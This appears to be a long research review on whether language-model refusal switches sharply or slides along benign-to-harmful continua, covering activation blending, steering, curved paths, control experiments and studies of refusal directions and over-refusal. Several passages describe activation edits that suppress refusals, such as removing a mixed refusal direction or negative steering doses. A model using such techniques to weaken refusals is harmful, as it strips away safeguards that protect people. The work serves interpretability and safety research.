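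Even a real jump in the activations may have little effect on the model's decisions. In Llama 3 8B, Cacioli added a vector that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. At layer 5, this changed the logit difference in the comparison task by 0.62, but at layer 16, where the activations showed the boundary much more clearly, the change was only 0.02. A sharp boundary in the activations therefore doesn't by itself explain a sharp boundary in behaviour, and connecting the two requires an intervention at the same layer.

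## How can a model be moved step by step from benign to harmful?

Measuring a boundary requires a series of steps from benign to harmful, which researchers can build in four ways. The first is to rewrite the request a little at a time. The other three change the model's activations instead of the text, by blending the activations of two requests, steering along one direction, or following the curved surface on which natural activations lie.

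| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten requests | The words, and the harm with them | Topic and sentence frame | Few, uneven steps |
| Straight-line interpolation | All differences between two activations, in proportion | The text of the prompt | Unnatural states between the ends |
| Steering | Position along one vector | The text, and everything perpendicular to the vector | No natural end point |
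| Curved path | Position along a curve fitted to real activations | The text, and closeness to natural activations | Needs real requests in between |

The same model could look sharp on one of these continua and graded on another.

### Rewriting the request

When requests are rewritten step by step, the model processes only ordinary text. For example, someone could ask how to get into a house without a key, where the house is their own, their sister's, their ex-partner's or a stranger's. The sentence frame stays the same, but the steps are few and probably unequal. Changing the sister to an ex-partner may add far more harm than changing one's own house to a sister's, so a jump in refusals there could reflect a jump in harm. Asking people to rate each request helps place it on the continuum, but the wording still changes at every step.

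Matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts lack the intermediate levels of severity that graded prompt sets include. *Safety for Whom?* used a generator to turn each harmful political prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart on the same topic, and discarded pairs that drifted off topic. After training on similar pairs, the model refused 88% of the 1,539 harmful prompts in the final test and 4% of the 1,539 benign ones.

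### Blending two activations

Activations allow much finer steps. The researcher runs the model on a benign request and a harmful one, records an activation from each, and blends them:

x(a) = (1 − a) x_benign + a x_harmful

At a = 0.3, every number in the vector is 30% of the way from its benign value to its harmful one. The researcher replaces an activation with x(a) while the model runs, and the later layers continue from there. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) did this with 50 evenly spaced values of a in Qwen2 and OLMo models, and measured how far the output moved. The prompts were ordinary English text with nothing to refuse.

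The formula doesn't specify which layer to blend at, and this choice alone can determine the shape of the curve. In the earlier example, one layer holds k (1 for "kill") and p (1 for "person"), and the next computes m = max(0, k + p − 1). Suppose the benign request is "pause a process", with k = p = 0, and the harmful one is "kill a person", with k = p = 1.

| a | m if the blend comes before this computation | m if the blend comes after it |
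|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle and last columns describe the same model and the same two requests. The harm signal rises evenly along the path in the last column, but in the middle column it stays at zero for the first half and then climbs twice as fast.

In the extreme case, the activations are blended at the last layer. The logit difference between "Sorry" and "Sure" is then a weighted sum of the activation (again setting aside the final rescaling), so it must change evenly along a straight line. If it is −7 for the benign request and +7 for the harmful one, refusal must rise from 10% to 90% over 0.31 of the path. This would be true of any model with those two end values, so we would learn nothing about how the model produced them. Blending at an earlier layer leaves more layers after it that can respond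 to the blend. When Janiak and colleagues moved the blend in Qwen2-1.5B from layer 1 to layer 7, the curves became smoother but still jumped near the middle.

### Which tokens to blend

Janiak and colleagues blended only the last token's activations. In their hand-written examples, the two prompts differed in just that token, such as "very" and "in", so its activations differed from the start. Chat requests, however, all end in the same template tokens. After one layer, the last token's activations should still be nearly identical for a request about a Python process and one about a murder, so blending them would do very little.

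In later layers, the last few tokens encode more of the decision whether to refuse. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* locates this decision at the template token where the prompt ends and the reply begins. Activations there spread over only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in the four models tested, compared with more than 33 at content tokens in the three models for which the paper gives a figure. Blending at the template token mostly changes a decision the model has largely made, while blending at the last token of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness direction, should come closer to changing the evidence for that decision.

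Blending one token's activation also leaves the other tokens unchanged, and later layers can use them to partly restore the original request. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) make this point in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* about their own experiments, which used questions about texts and images rather than refusal. They replaced the final token's activation under one instruction with its activation under another. They stress that this differs from running the model on the second instruction, because the rest of the first prompt is still there.

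A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the logit difference for refusing is −6 for the benign request and +6 for the harmful one. Let 70% of it come from the final token's activation and 30% from what later layers read from the other tokens. Blending only the final token inside the benign prompt gives

z = 0.7 × (12a − 6) + 0.3 × (−6) = 8.4a − 6

| What the researcher blends | Refusals at a = 0 | Threshold | Refusals at a = 1 |
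|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, inside the benign prompt | <1% | 0.71 | 92% |
| Final token, inside the harmful prompt | 8% | 0.29 | >99% |
| All tokens | <1% | 0.50 | >99% |

The gap between 0.71 and 0.29 comes entirely from the tokens left unblended, but a researcher who began one series from the benign prompt and the other from the harmful prompt could easily mistake it for hysteresis. A simple check is to compare the model's behaviour at a = 1 with its behaviour on the real harmful request.

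Blending every token avoids the problem, at least for the first token of the reply. Later tokens also pass through the layers below the blend, where the model has stored values from the original prompt. Blending at the input, before the first layer, would avoid that too. But either way, each token in one prompt needs a counterpart in the other, which is easiest if both prompts have the same number of tokens and differ in one or two places.

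When two prompts differ in length, researchers need a rule for pairing their tokens. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes one for prompts that mention different sums of money and time spans. The rule matches fixed markers in the template, then pairs the tokens between them by relative position. If a stretch runs from position 10 to 14 in one prompt and from 10 to 16 in the other, position 12 pairs with position 13. This works for rigid templates, but in free text it could pair unrelated words, such as "kill" and "the".

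### Length and angle

Points on the straight line between two different vectors of equal length are shorter than either vector. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c, the midpoint has length √((1 + c)/2). If c = 0.5 (an angle of 60 degrees), the midpoint has length √0.75, or about 0.87.

| a | Length of x(a) | Angle from the benign vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 13.9° |
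| 0.5 | 0.87 | 30.0° |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 46.1° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60.0° |

Most models rescale an activation to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward block, so the block's input depends mainly on the activation's direction. Equal steps in a do not turn the vector by equal angles. Each of the two middle quarters of the path turns it by 16.1 degrees, and each of the two outer quarters by 13.9. At the midpoint the vector turns about 10% faster than average, so a boundary there looks about 10% narrower than it would if measured by angle. With perpendicular endpoints, the vector would turn 27% faster than average at the midpoint. These distortions are far too small to make a gradual change look abrupt.

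The lost length also makes the output of every later block larger relative to the blended vector, by about 15% when the vector is at 0.87 of its normal length. Rescaling doesn't prevent this, because it changes only the input to each block and leaves the residual stream itself short.

Janiak and colleagues expect points on most straight lines between activations to stay near the usual length because the space has so many dimensions, but this also depends on how similar the two activations are. If they have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, their midpoint has 0.99 times that length. Two random vectors of equal length in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so their midpoint has only about 0.71 times their length. The cosine for each pair is easy to compute and worth reporting.

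One remedy is to move along the arc. If θ is the angle between the two vectors, then

x(a) = [sin((1 − a)θ) x_benign + sin(aθ) x_harmful] / sin θ

keeps the length at 1 and turns the vector by the same angle at every step. Real activations differ in length, so the researcher would also have to choose a length for each step.

Keeping the original length isn't always best, however. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated the angle of activations from their length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It tested truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, but not refusal. Probes trained on rescaled activations worked about as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing, so the concepts lay in the angle. But strong steering with the length held fixed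 made the models markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. At the strongest setting, making the steered activations 20% longer than normal gave the best predictions in every test.

### Steering along one direction

Interpolation changes everything that differs between two requests, including topic and wording. Steering changes only the position along one chosen vector, so it can test a specific hypothesis about what drives refusal. However, its scale has no natural ends. A strength of 1 on the difference-in-means vector is the distance between the average harmless and average harmful activations, but for other vectors the number is close to arbitrary.

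In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) show that the steering strength needed to raise refusals varies widely between features. They steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into thousands of separate directions, and recorded the smallest strength that raised refusals by ten percentage points. At one layer of Gemma 2 2B, that strength ranged from 2 to 10 among the features that worked at all. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for their eleven types of refusal had similar effects only at high strength. At moderate strength, the directions from safety and content-policy refusals raised the refusal rate steeply, while those from refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests raised it more gradually.

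Steering at a fixed strength also moves different requests to different projections. In the earlier worked example, the harmless instructions D, E and F had projections of −0.2, −1.2 and 0.2, and the threshold was 2.1. Steering at half strength adds 2.5 to each, giving 2.3, 1.3 and 2.7, so only D and F cross the threshold. As with topics that have different thresholds, averaging over such requests would make an abrupt switch look gradual. Choosing the strength separately for each request, so that all of them reach the same projection, avoids this problem.

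### States that no prompt produces

Real activations fill only a small part of the activation space, and a straight line between two of them can leave that part. In the k and p example, a blend of "kill a process" and "kill a person" has p = 0.5, which no prompt in the example produces because no request concerns something halfway between a process and a person. The later layers still compute something from this blend, but they did not receive inputs like it in training.

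This problem is more serious for measuring boundaries than for most work with activations, because measuring a threshold depends on the middle of the path, while testing whether a direction can cause refusal depends mainly on the end.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that three common ways of editing activations all produced states further from the natural ones than chance variation would explain. One of the three added the difference between two averages, much as steering does. They distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect the rest of the network, from pernicious ones, which activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't use. On a blended path from benign to harmful, a pernicious departure could trigger refusal for reasons unrelated to harm, or suppress a refusal that a real borderline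 request would have received.

Measuring how far each blended activation lies from the nearest real one doesn't work well as a safeguard. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an edit pushed the model outside its usual range, so they knew exactly which edits succeeded for the wrong reason. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation was worse than guessing at identifying those edits, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. The misleading edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than the sound ones did.

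Liu and Chen had more success by restricting each later neuron to its range in normal runs with the same output, then checking how much of the decision survived. This method identified misleading edits with an AUROC of 0.82 or higher when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In models without planted pathways, they found almost no misleading edits in GPT-2 and Pythia, but about 30% of successful edits looked suspect in one subject-verb agreement test on Qwen2.5-7B. A refusal study could use the same method by restricting later neurons to their ranges in ordinary refusals.

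### Straight and curved paths

If natural activations lie along a curve, a researcher can fit the curve and move activations along it instead of along a straight line. Three studies from 2026 compare the two kinds of path, but none tested refusal.

The clearest example of step-by-step steering comes from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer. The seven averages form a loop in the order of the week. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through these averages, then moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

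Along the curve, the model's answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours (called "teleportation" in the paper), and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. Simple geometry suggests why. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday would be 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the line between them would be only 0.22 of a radius from the centre, so its distance to each of the seven days would be fairly similar.

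The authors also measured how far the outputs strayed from the model's normal ones, adding up the distance along each path:

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

An abrupt change in refusal along a straight line from benign to harmful activations can result from the choice of path. But the curved path is smooth partly by construction, because it runs through the average activations for the days in between. Fitting a similar curve for refusal would first require a good series of real requests, rewritten to have intermediate levels of harm. If natural activations form two clusters with nothing between them, there is no curve to follow, and any path has to cross the gap.

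Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3.2-1B estimates the mean of a distribution by giving it long lists of random numbers and looking at its predictions for the next number. Lists with a mean of 300 and lists with a mean of 700 both had a standard deviation of 100. Halfway along the straight path between them, the model should have predicted numbers around 500 with that same spread, but the spread was much larger. The curved path largely preserved it. A straight path may similarly bring refusal close to 50% by making all of the model's predictions less certain, whereas a real borderline request would create uncertainty only about whether to help.

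*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides less relevant and more mixed evidence. It uses a kernel method, which maps activations into a space where certain curves become straight lines, takes a step there, and maps the result back approximately. In two small models, this curved steering shifted choices about power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) more than straight steering did in seven of eight comparisons. For tone of voice, it did better in three of eight, worse in four, and the same in one. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, it raised a rudeness score by 26 points, compared with 86 for straight steering. These results show how far each method can push a model, but not whether the states along the way are natural or in the right order.

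### Controls for a refusal study

No study seems to have estimated the threshold, width and hysteresis of the refusal boundary along interpolated activations. In the nearest work, Janiak and colleagues interpolated activations but did not study refusal, Gupta and Tanwisuth applied signal detection theory to refusal but varied only prompts, and Cacioli looked for category boundaries in activations for numbers. A study that combined these approaches would need several controls to tell a refusal boundary from a side effect of the method.

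The most useful control is probably a path between two benign requests. If refusals appear in the middle of that path, the unnatural blended state is causing them. On a path between two harmful requests, the model should refuse all the way along, and a drop in refusals midway would mean that blending damages refusal. Both controls should match the main path in layer, token positions and the distance between the two ends.

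Steering experiments usually use a random direction of equal size as a control. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* applied a version of this control to sparse autoencoder features. Setting 250 harm-related features to their typical level for harmful prompts made Gemma-2-9B refuse 8 of 50 benign questions, including one about learning Spanish. Changing random features by the same amount had no comparable effect, so this small rise in refusals depended on which features changed. Random directions are a fairly lenient control, though, because most of them may have little effect on later layers. The difference between two groups of benign requests is a stricter control because the model normally produces that kind of variation.

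Researchers should also read whole replies, not only the first token. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) steered models towards refusing factual questions they could not answer. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering could make every reply open like a refusal, but only about a third were refusals. The rest went back to answering. Forcing the same opening words without changing the activations gave the same refusal rate. A curve based on the first token would have put the boundary far too early.

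Strong edits can make a model produce nonsense. Khan and colleagues discarded a reply if it had fewer than five tokens, repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, or was extremely improbable according to the unsteered model. About 24% of the results at one layer failed these checks. Discarding them is reasonable when comparing features, but it can distort a refusal curve if the failures cluster in one part of the path. If 100 replies at the midpoint include 30 refusals, 30 answers and 40 incoherent replies, the refusal rate is 50% without the incoherent replies and 30% with them. The share of incoherent replies therefore needs its own curve.

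## Does refusal flip or slide when activations are changed in small steps?

Refusal slides when averaged over many prompts. In studies that steer models at several strengths, the share of prompts a model refuses usually climbs over a wide range of strengths. Each prompt could still flip abruptly at its own strength, because averaging over prompts with different thresholds smooths out any jumps. One reason to expect jumps is that, with ordinary text, a model's output often stays nearly constant while an activation changes, and then shifts all at once.

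### Stable regions

Janiak and colleagues described this pattern in 2024. As they blended one prompt's activations into those of a dissimilar prompt, the model's final activation hardly moved near either end and jumped in between. The logits for the two prompts' most likely next words changed in a similar way, so the jump affected what the model would write. The researchers call a set of activations that all give nearly the same output a stable region.

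Prompts with similar meanings behaved differently. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which Janiak and colleagues take as a sign that both prompts lie in one region. (They scaled every curve to end at 1, so a straight line can represent a very small change.)

They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books. The results showed that models acquire stable regions during training. The curves were close to straight lines in untrained models and grew sharper with training, and larger models had steeper jumps. Maps of the outputs from blends of three activations also changed, from smooth gradients of colour before training to solid patches whose borders narrowed as training continued.

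No single layer has to switch abruptly to create such a border. Suppose that an activation lies a fraction *a* of the way from one prompt to another, and that each later layer nudges it slightly towards the nearer end, so that

new a = 3a² − 2a³

| Starting blend | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
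| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

One layer makes the curve 1.5 times as steep in the middle, and six layers make it about 11 times as steep. This would explain why blending at layer 7 gave smoother curves than blending at layer 1, since fewer layers remained to sharpen the change.

Later work mostly supports the finding that these curves have flat parts. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes robustness to small changes as a known property of normal activations. It adds that the flat parts are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement, and that models are more sensitive in some directions than in others. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added vectors to activations and tracked how much of each vector remained in later layers. The activations became more similar to the undisturbed ones from layer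 to layer, and their projection onto the added vector decayed exponentially. The decay is better evidence of robustness, because similarity would also rise if later layers added large vectors.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that later layers only partly undid changes to a few directions that matter most for the next token. The remaining error was larger in GPT-OSS and in models that route tokens to sub-networks, reaching about 30 degrees in GPT-OSS 120B. Small changes spread over thousands of other directions could alter the output as much as completely scrambling four of the important ones. A region that looks flat along one path may therefore not be flat along another.

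These findings support the idea that models damp small disturbances, but they are weaker evidence that region borders follow differences in meaning. Janiak and colleagues also found similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families but not in Gemma, so the findings may not apply to the many refusal experiments that use Gemma models.

### Would a sharp refusal border be special?

"How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a person?" have similar wording, but a chat model should begin its replies to them differently. If stable regions depend on what the model will write next, the two requests probably lie in different regions. A sharp border between them might then have nothing to do with harm, since there could be an equally sharp border between a request for a poem and a request for a table.

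A control path between two benign requests whose replies open differently could test whether refusal switches unusually abruptly. It would do so only if its border were clearly narrower than the control path's. If the two were equally narrow, refusal would still be sharp in practice, but only in the same way as other choices of words.

Given stable regions, weak steering should do almost nothing, and refusals should then rise quickly once the activation nears the border.

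### Eleven directions and one dial

Joad and colleagues provide the most detailed refusal curves. They estimated a difference-in-means direction for each of eleven types of refusal, using 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 benign ones. The types include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, requests too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as a person.

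In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different types of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were nearly the same (0.92), while those for over-refusal and incomplete requests were almost perpendicular (−0.06). Sampling error can't explain these differences, because directions estimated from separate samples of the same type had similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

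The team then steered the model along each direction on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. The table shows refusals for one steep and one gradual direction.

| Steering strength | Advice: harmful | Advice: benign | Incomplete: harmful | Incomplete: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 29% | 94% | 20% |
| 30 | 98% | 82% | 92% | 38% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

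We can learn little about the boundary from the harmful prompts here, because the model refused nearly all of them even at the lowest strength. The benign columns can give a rough threshold and width, but first we need the refusal rate without steering. The paper puts it at 50% for both harmful and benign prompts, since half the prompts in each group are ones that the unsteered model refuses. That is hard to reconcile with the benign refusal rate of 20% to 29% at strength 10 for all eleven directions, because steering towards refusal shouldn't halve over-refusal. For Llama-3-8B, the paper reports unsteered rates of 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for benign ones. An unsteered rate of about 20% seems more plausible for benign prompts in Gemma.

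With that floor and no lapses, the logistic curve gives these estimates:

| Direction | Threshold (midpoint of the rise) | Width of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | about 23 | about 27 |
| Incomplete | about 65 | about 100 |

These estimates are rough because each curve has only four points, and the paper's main results give 94% instead of 88% for incomplete requests at strength 100. But in both cases the rise spans a wider range of strengths than the distance from zero to its midpoint, so the change looks gradual in the pooled data.

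The angle between the two directions partly explains why their thresholds and widths differ. Their cosine similarity is 0.47, so if refusal depended only on the advice direction, the threshold and width along the other direction would both be about 2.1 times as large as along the advice direction, or roughly 48 and 57. The estimated threshold of 65 is fairly close to this prediction, but the estimated width of 100 is well above it.

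Llama's results look more like a plateau. Steering along the advice direction raised over-refusal from 26% at strength 0 to 31% at strength 1, and to 100% at strength 2.5. Most of the rise happened between 1 and 2.5, where Joad and colleagues report no measurements. Refusal of harmful prompts rose earlier, from 44% to 58% by strength 1.

These curves don't show how refusal changes for a single prompt. Each refusal rate is measured across 100 prompts, half of them chosen because the model normally refuses them, so the thresholds probably differ widely between prompts. The paper also doesn't say whether the model used greedy decoding or sampling.

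### Why different directions do the same thing

At high strength, almost every direction made all three models refuse nearly all prompts, benign or harmful. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which made Qwen-7B-Chat refuse only about half the prompts.

The directions are much less interchangeable when researchers remove them. In Gemma, removing any one of the eleven undid at most 14% of refusals, but removing a direction built from a mixture of all eleven types undid 81%.

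A vector that only partly aligns with the refusal direction would produce this asymmetry. Suppose that refusal depends on one direction s, and that a researcher has found a vector u with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it. Adding u moves the activation half as far along s as adding s would, and the researcher can make up the difference by doubling the strength. The researcher can't compensate this way when removing the component along u. If the activation points along s, removal leaves 1 − 0.5², or 75%, of its projection onto s.

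The sparse autoencoder results also suggest that different types of refusal share a core set of features. For each of eleven types of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked the features at three layers by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. Between 878 and 893 of the top 1,000 features appeared in all eleven lists, depending on the layer. This overlap may be inflated because ten of the lists used the same benign prompts, and a feature that is usually inactive on those prompts tends to rank higher in all ten.

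The wording of the refusals does vary with the steering direction. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, the model responded to a question about stealing money from an old lady by saying it didn't understand. When steered along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, Gemma cited its limitations as an AI in every refusal.

The automatic judge counted both kinds as refusals, along with a reply that asked what food a friend likes before recommending a restaurant. It agreed with 96% of the labels on which human annotators were unanimous, but annotators disagreed on borderline replies like that one. Counting requests for clarification separately would probably lower the curve for incomplete requests and make it look even more gradual.

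### Single words as small steps

Adding a word to the prompt is a less artificial way to make small changes. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) found that adding one harm-related word, unrelated to the request, to the end of a harmful prompt raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points in eight models from the Qwen3.5, Llama 3.2, Gemma 4 and Phi-4 families.

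To find out what these words had in common, Zhang and colleagues combined each of 96 prompts with each of 24 word pairs, such as "bomb" and "garden". For each combination, they measured the activation just before the reply with each word and subtracted the neutral word's activation from the harm word's. They averaged the differences, which cancels much of what is specific to one prompt or word. The average for each of 21 words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.82 with the overall average, so different harm words push the activation in similar directions.

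Steering doses were measured in units of that overall average's size, so a dose of +1 changes the activation about as much as one typical harm word does. The researchers added each dose at the last two tokens before the reply, and only while the model was reading the prompt. In all eight models, a dose of +1.5 raised refusals of the original prompts by 4 to 39 points. A dose of −1.5 lowered refusals of prompts with an added harm word by 9 to 28 points. Half doses had smaller effects in the same direction, while random vectors of equal length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

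Qwen3.5-4B was also tested over a wider range of doses on 1,319 benign prompts that look harmful. It refused 67% of them at a dose of −3, 86% at −0.5, 89% without steering and 95% at +1.5. A logistic curve through the reported rates has a slope of about 0.5 per unit of dose, so refusal would rise from 10% to 90% over about nine units. The threshold, where the model would refuse half the prompts, would be near −4, outside the range tested.

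That slope is very gradual, but it depends heavily on the choice of prompts. On another set of 136 prompts, the same model's refusals rose by 34 points at +1.5, compared with 6 here. The difference is partly because a rate of 89% leaves little room to rise. The benchmark probably also includes many prompts so far inside the refusal region that a dose of −3 doesn't bring them near the border.

Zhang and colleagues used the same direction to rank words. They appended each of 71,583 words to 48 benign prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and measured how far each word moved the activation along that direction. The words that moved it furthest towards refusal, which they call "feared" words, were sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes. Words for a style of writing, such as "poetic" and "whimsical", moved it furthest away from refusal. Words they had expected to reduce refusals,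 such as those suggesting an educational or professional purpose, didn't do so.

They then chose words from eight levels of this ranking and appended them to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, the change in refusal rose with each level, from −17 points at the bottom to +37 at the top. Each of the other seven models had its own ranking, and at least five of the seven steps between neighbouring levels went in the expected direction. Refusal seems to slide here, and unnatural activations can't be the cause because every point comes from ordinary text.

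The added word isn't part of the original request, so this is not a continuum of harm in the usual sense. But the models often treated the word as part of the request. When a benign prompt ended in one of ten strongly feared words, nearly 99% of Qwen3.5-4B's refusals addressed the word as something the user wanted. The direction also clearly separated XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts containing "kill", so it isn't a simple keyword detector.

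This study comes closer than the others to measuring single prompts. It sampled ten or twenty answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, enough to see whether individual prompts pass through intermediate refusal rates. However, it reports the effects of steering and of ranked words as averages. An average rise of 37 points could mean that every prompt moved from 50% to 87%, or that about three quarters of them rose from 50% to 100% and the rest did not change.

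The sampling settings also sharpen the ends of any single-prompt curve. The software sampled only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the toy model with two opening words, this turns a 95% chance of refusal into 100% and a 5% chance into zero. Chances between 10% and 90% don't change, so the curve's width stays the same, but refusal or compliance looks more certain near the ends than it is.

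### When stronger steering reduces refusal

Refusal can rise and then fall as steering strength increases. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered two small Qwen3 models along a refusal feature. Refusals of harmful prompts peaked at strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5 and then fell almost to zero.

He and colleagues attribute the fall to steering that disrupts the model too much. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and incoherent text rarely does, so the fall probably doesn't mean that the models became willing to help. Steering with a random feature had a similar effect in their main experiments, cutting Qwen3-4B's refusals of XSTest's unsafe prompts from 69% to 2%. This suggests that the useful steering strengths were already close to the damaging ones.

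Incoherent replies can distort the recorded refusal curve. Suppose the chance that a coherent reply is a refusal follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at strength 5 and a slope of 1, and the chance that a reply is coherent falls equally steeply around strength 8. If incoherent replies never count as refusals, the recorded refusal rate is the product of the two chances. It peaks at 67% at strength 6.5 and then declines, although the refusal rate among coherent replies keeps rising towards 100%.

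Fitting a standard curve to such data can put the threshold in the wrong place. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found an example in OLMo-2-7B. When the model worked as an agent, the steering effect on refusal was close to its maximum at strength 30 and had vanished at 43. Only 23% of replies were coherent at strength 30, and 1% at 43. The fitted curve sloped downwards and put the midpoint at 37, in the middle of the collapse. This midpoint suggested that the model needed about 20 more units of steering as an agent than in ordinary chat, whereas the point where the data first crossed the halfway level suggested about 4 fewer. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions.

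He and colleagues used greedy decoding and averaged over hundreds of prompts, so the rising part of their curve shows only how many prompts had switched by each strength.

### Thresholds set at a ten-point rise

The ten-point threshold that Khan and colleagues used to compare features is practical because a feature can reach it well before the model's output degrades. But it doesn't mark where refusal is 50% likely, and it doesn't separate a curve's position from its steepness.

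Suppose a model refuses 30% of a set of prompts without steering. Steering with one feature raises refusals along a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, so they reach 40% at a strength of 4.4, 50% at 8.5 and 90% only at about 30. Steering with another feature has no effect up to a strength of 4, then raises refusals to 100% by 5. Khan and colleagues tested strengths that went from 3 to 5 to 10, so both features would have a threshold of 5 in their test.

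The choice of a ten-point rise also affects how many features have a threshold. For one set of features in Gemma 2 2B, 3% never reached a five-point rise at any tested strength, and 30% never reached a twenty-point rise. Dropping these features would make the set look easier to steer than it is. Khan and colleagues keep them in their rank comparisons and treat their thresholds as lying beyond the tested range.

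The thresholds are probably too high as well, because the keyword classifier missed many refusals. In a check of 160 replies, it found only 57.5% of them, missing those that criticised a request without a phrase like "I can't". At the highest strength, it agreed with an independent judge only half the time. Since each refusal rate is an average over 100 prompts, a ten-point rise could come from ten prompts flipping from compliance to refusal or from all 100 becoming slightly more likely to draw a refusal.

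### A shifted curve or a lower one?

When steering has less effect in one setting than in another, the dose-response curve may have shifted sideways, so that the same effect needs a larger dose, or it may have become lower, so that no dose has the full effect. Pinto calls the curve's position potency and its height efficacy, terms borrowed from pharmacology.

Measuring refusal at only one steering strength isn't enough to distinguish a shift in the steering curve from a lower maximum refusal rate. Suppose a model's curve in ordinary chat has a midpoint of 10 and a slope of 0.5, so it refuses 50% of prompts at strength 10, but it refuses only 27% at that strength when it works as an agent. The midpoint could have moved to 12, or it could still be 10 with a refusal rate that never rises above 54%. At strength 16 the difference would be easy to see, because the model would refuse 88% of prompts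 in the first case and 51% in the second.

Pinto measured complete curves for several models, both in chat and in an agent setting where the models could call simulated tools. Some experiments steered towards refusal and others away from it. These are the midpoints for steering towards refusal:

| Model | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.8 | 17.5 |
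| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.0 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2,320 | 1,434 |

The units differ between models, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma needed about 62% as much steering in the agent setting as in chat. Llama needed about a fifth more, but the evidence for that increase was weaker under a stricter rule about which steering strengths to include. The small difference for Qwen2.5-3B could easily be due to chance.

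The fitted maximum effects were almost the same in the chat and agent settings, so the settings differed mainly in potency. A ratio of effects at a single strength would have hidden this. For Qwen2.5-7B, the effect in the agent setting was ten times the effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another.

A change of setting can therefore change how strong steering must be to produce refusal without changing the highest refusal rate it can reach. The steepness sometimes changed too. In three of the five cases Pinto tested for this, the distance between the two curves differed between the 25% and 75% levels. But Pinto used greedy decoding on about 200 prompts per curve, so a steeper curve may only mean that the prompts switched at more similar strengths.

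## Does refusal rise steadily with the harmfulness of the request?

Refusal rises with the harmfulness of the request on average, but seldom in even steps, and the steps differ between models. Several studies have sorted requests into levels of harm and counted refusals at each level. People or written rules assigned those levels, so the counts show roughly where refusal rises but are much weaker evidence of how sharply it rises.

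### Five levels of harm

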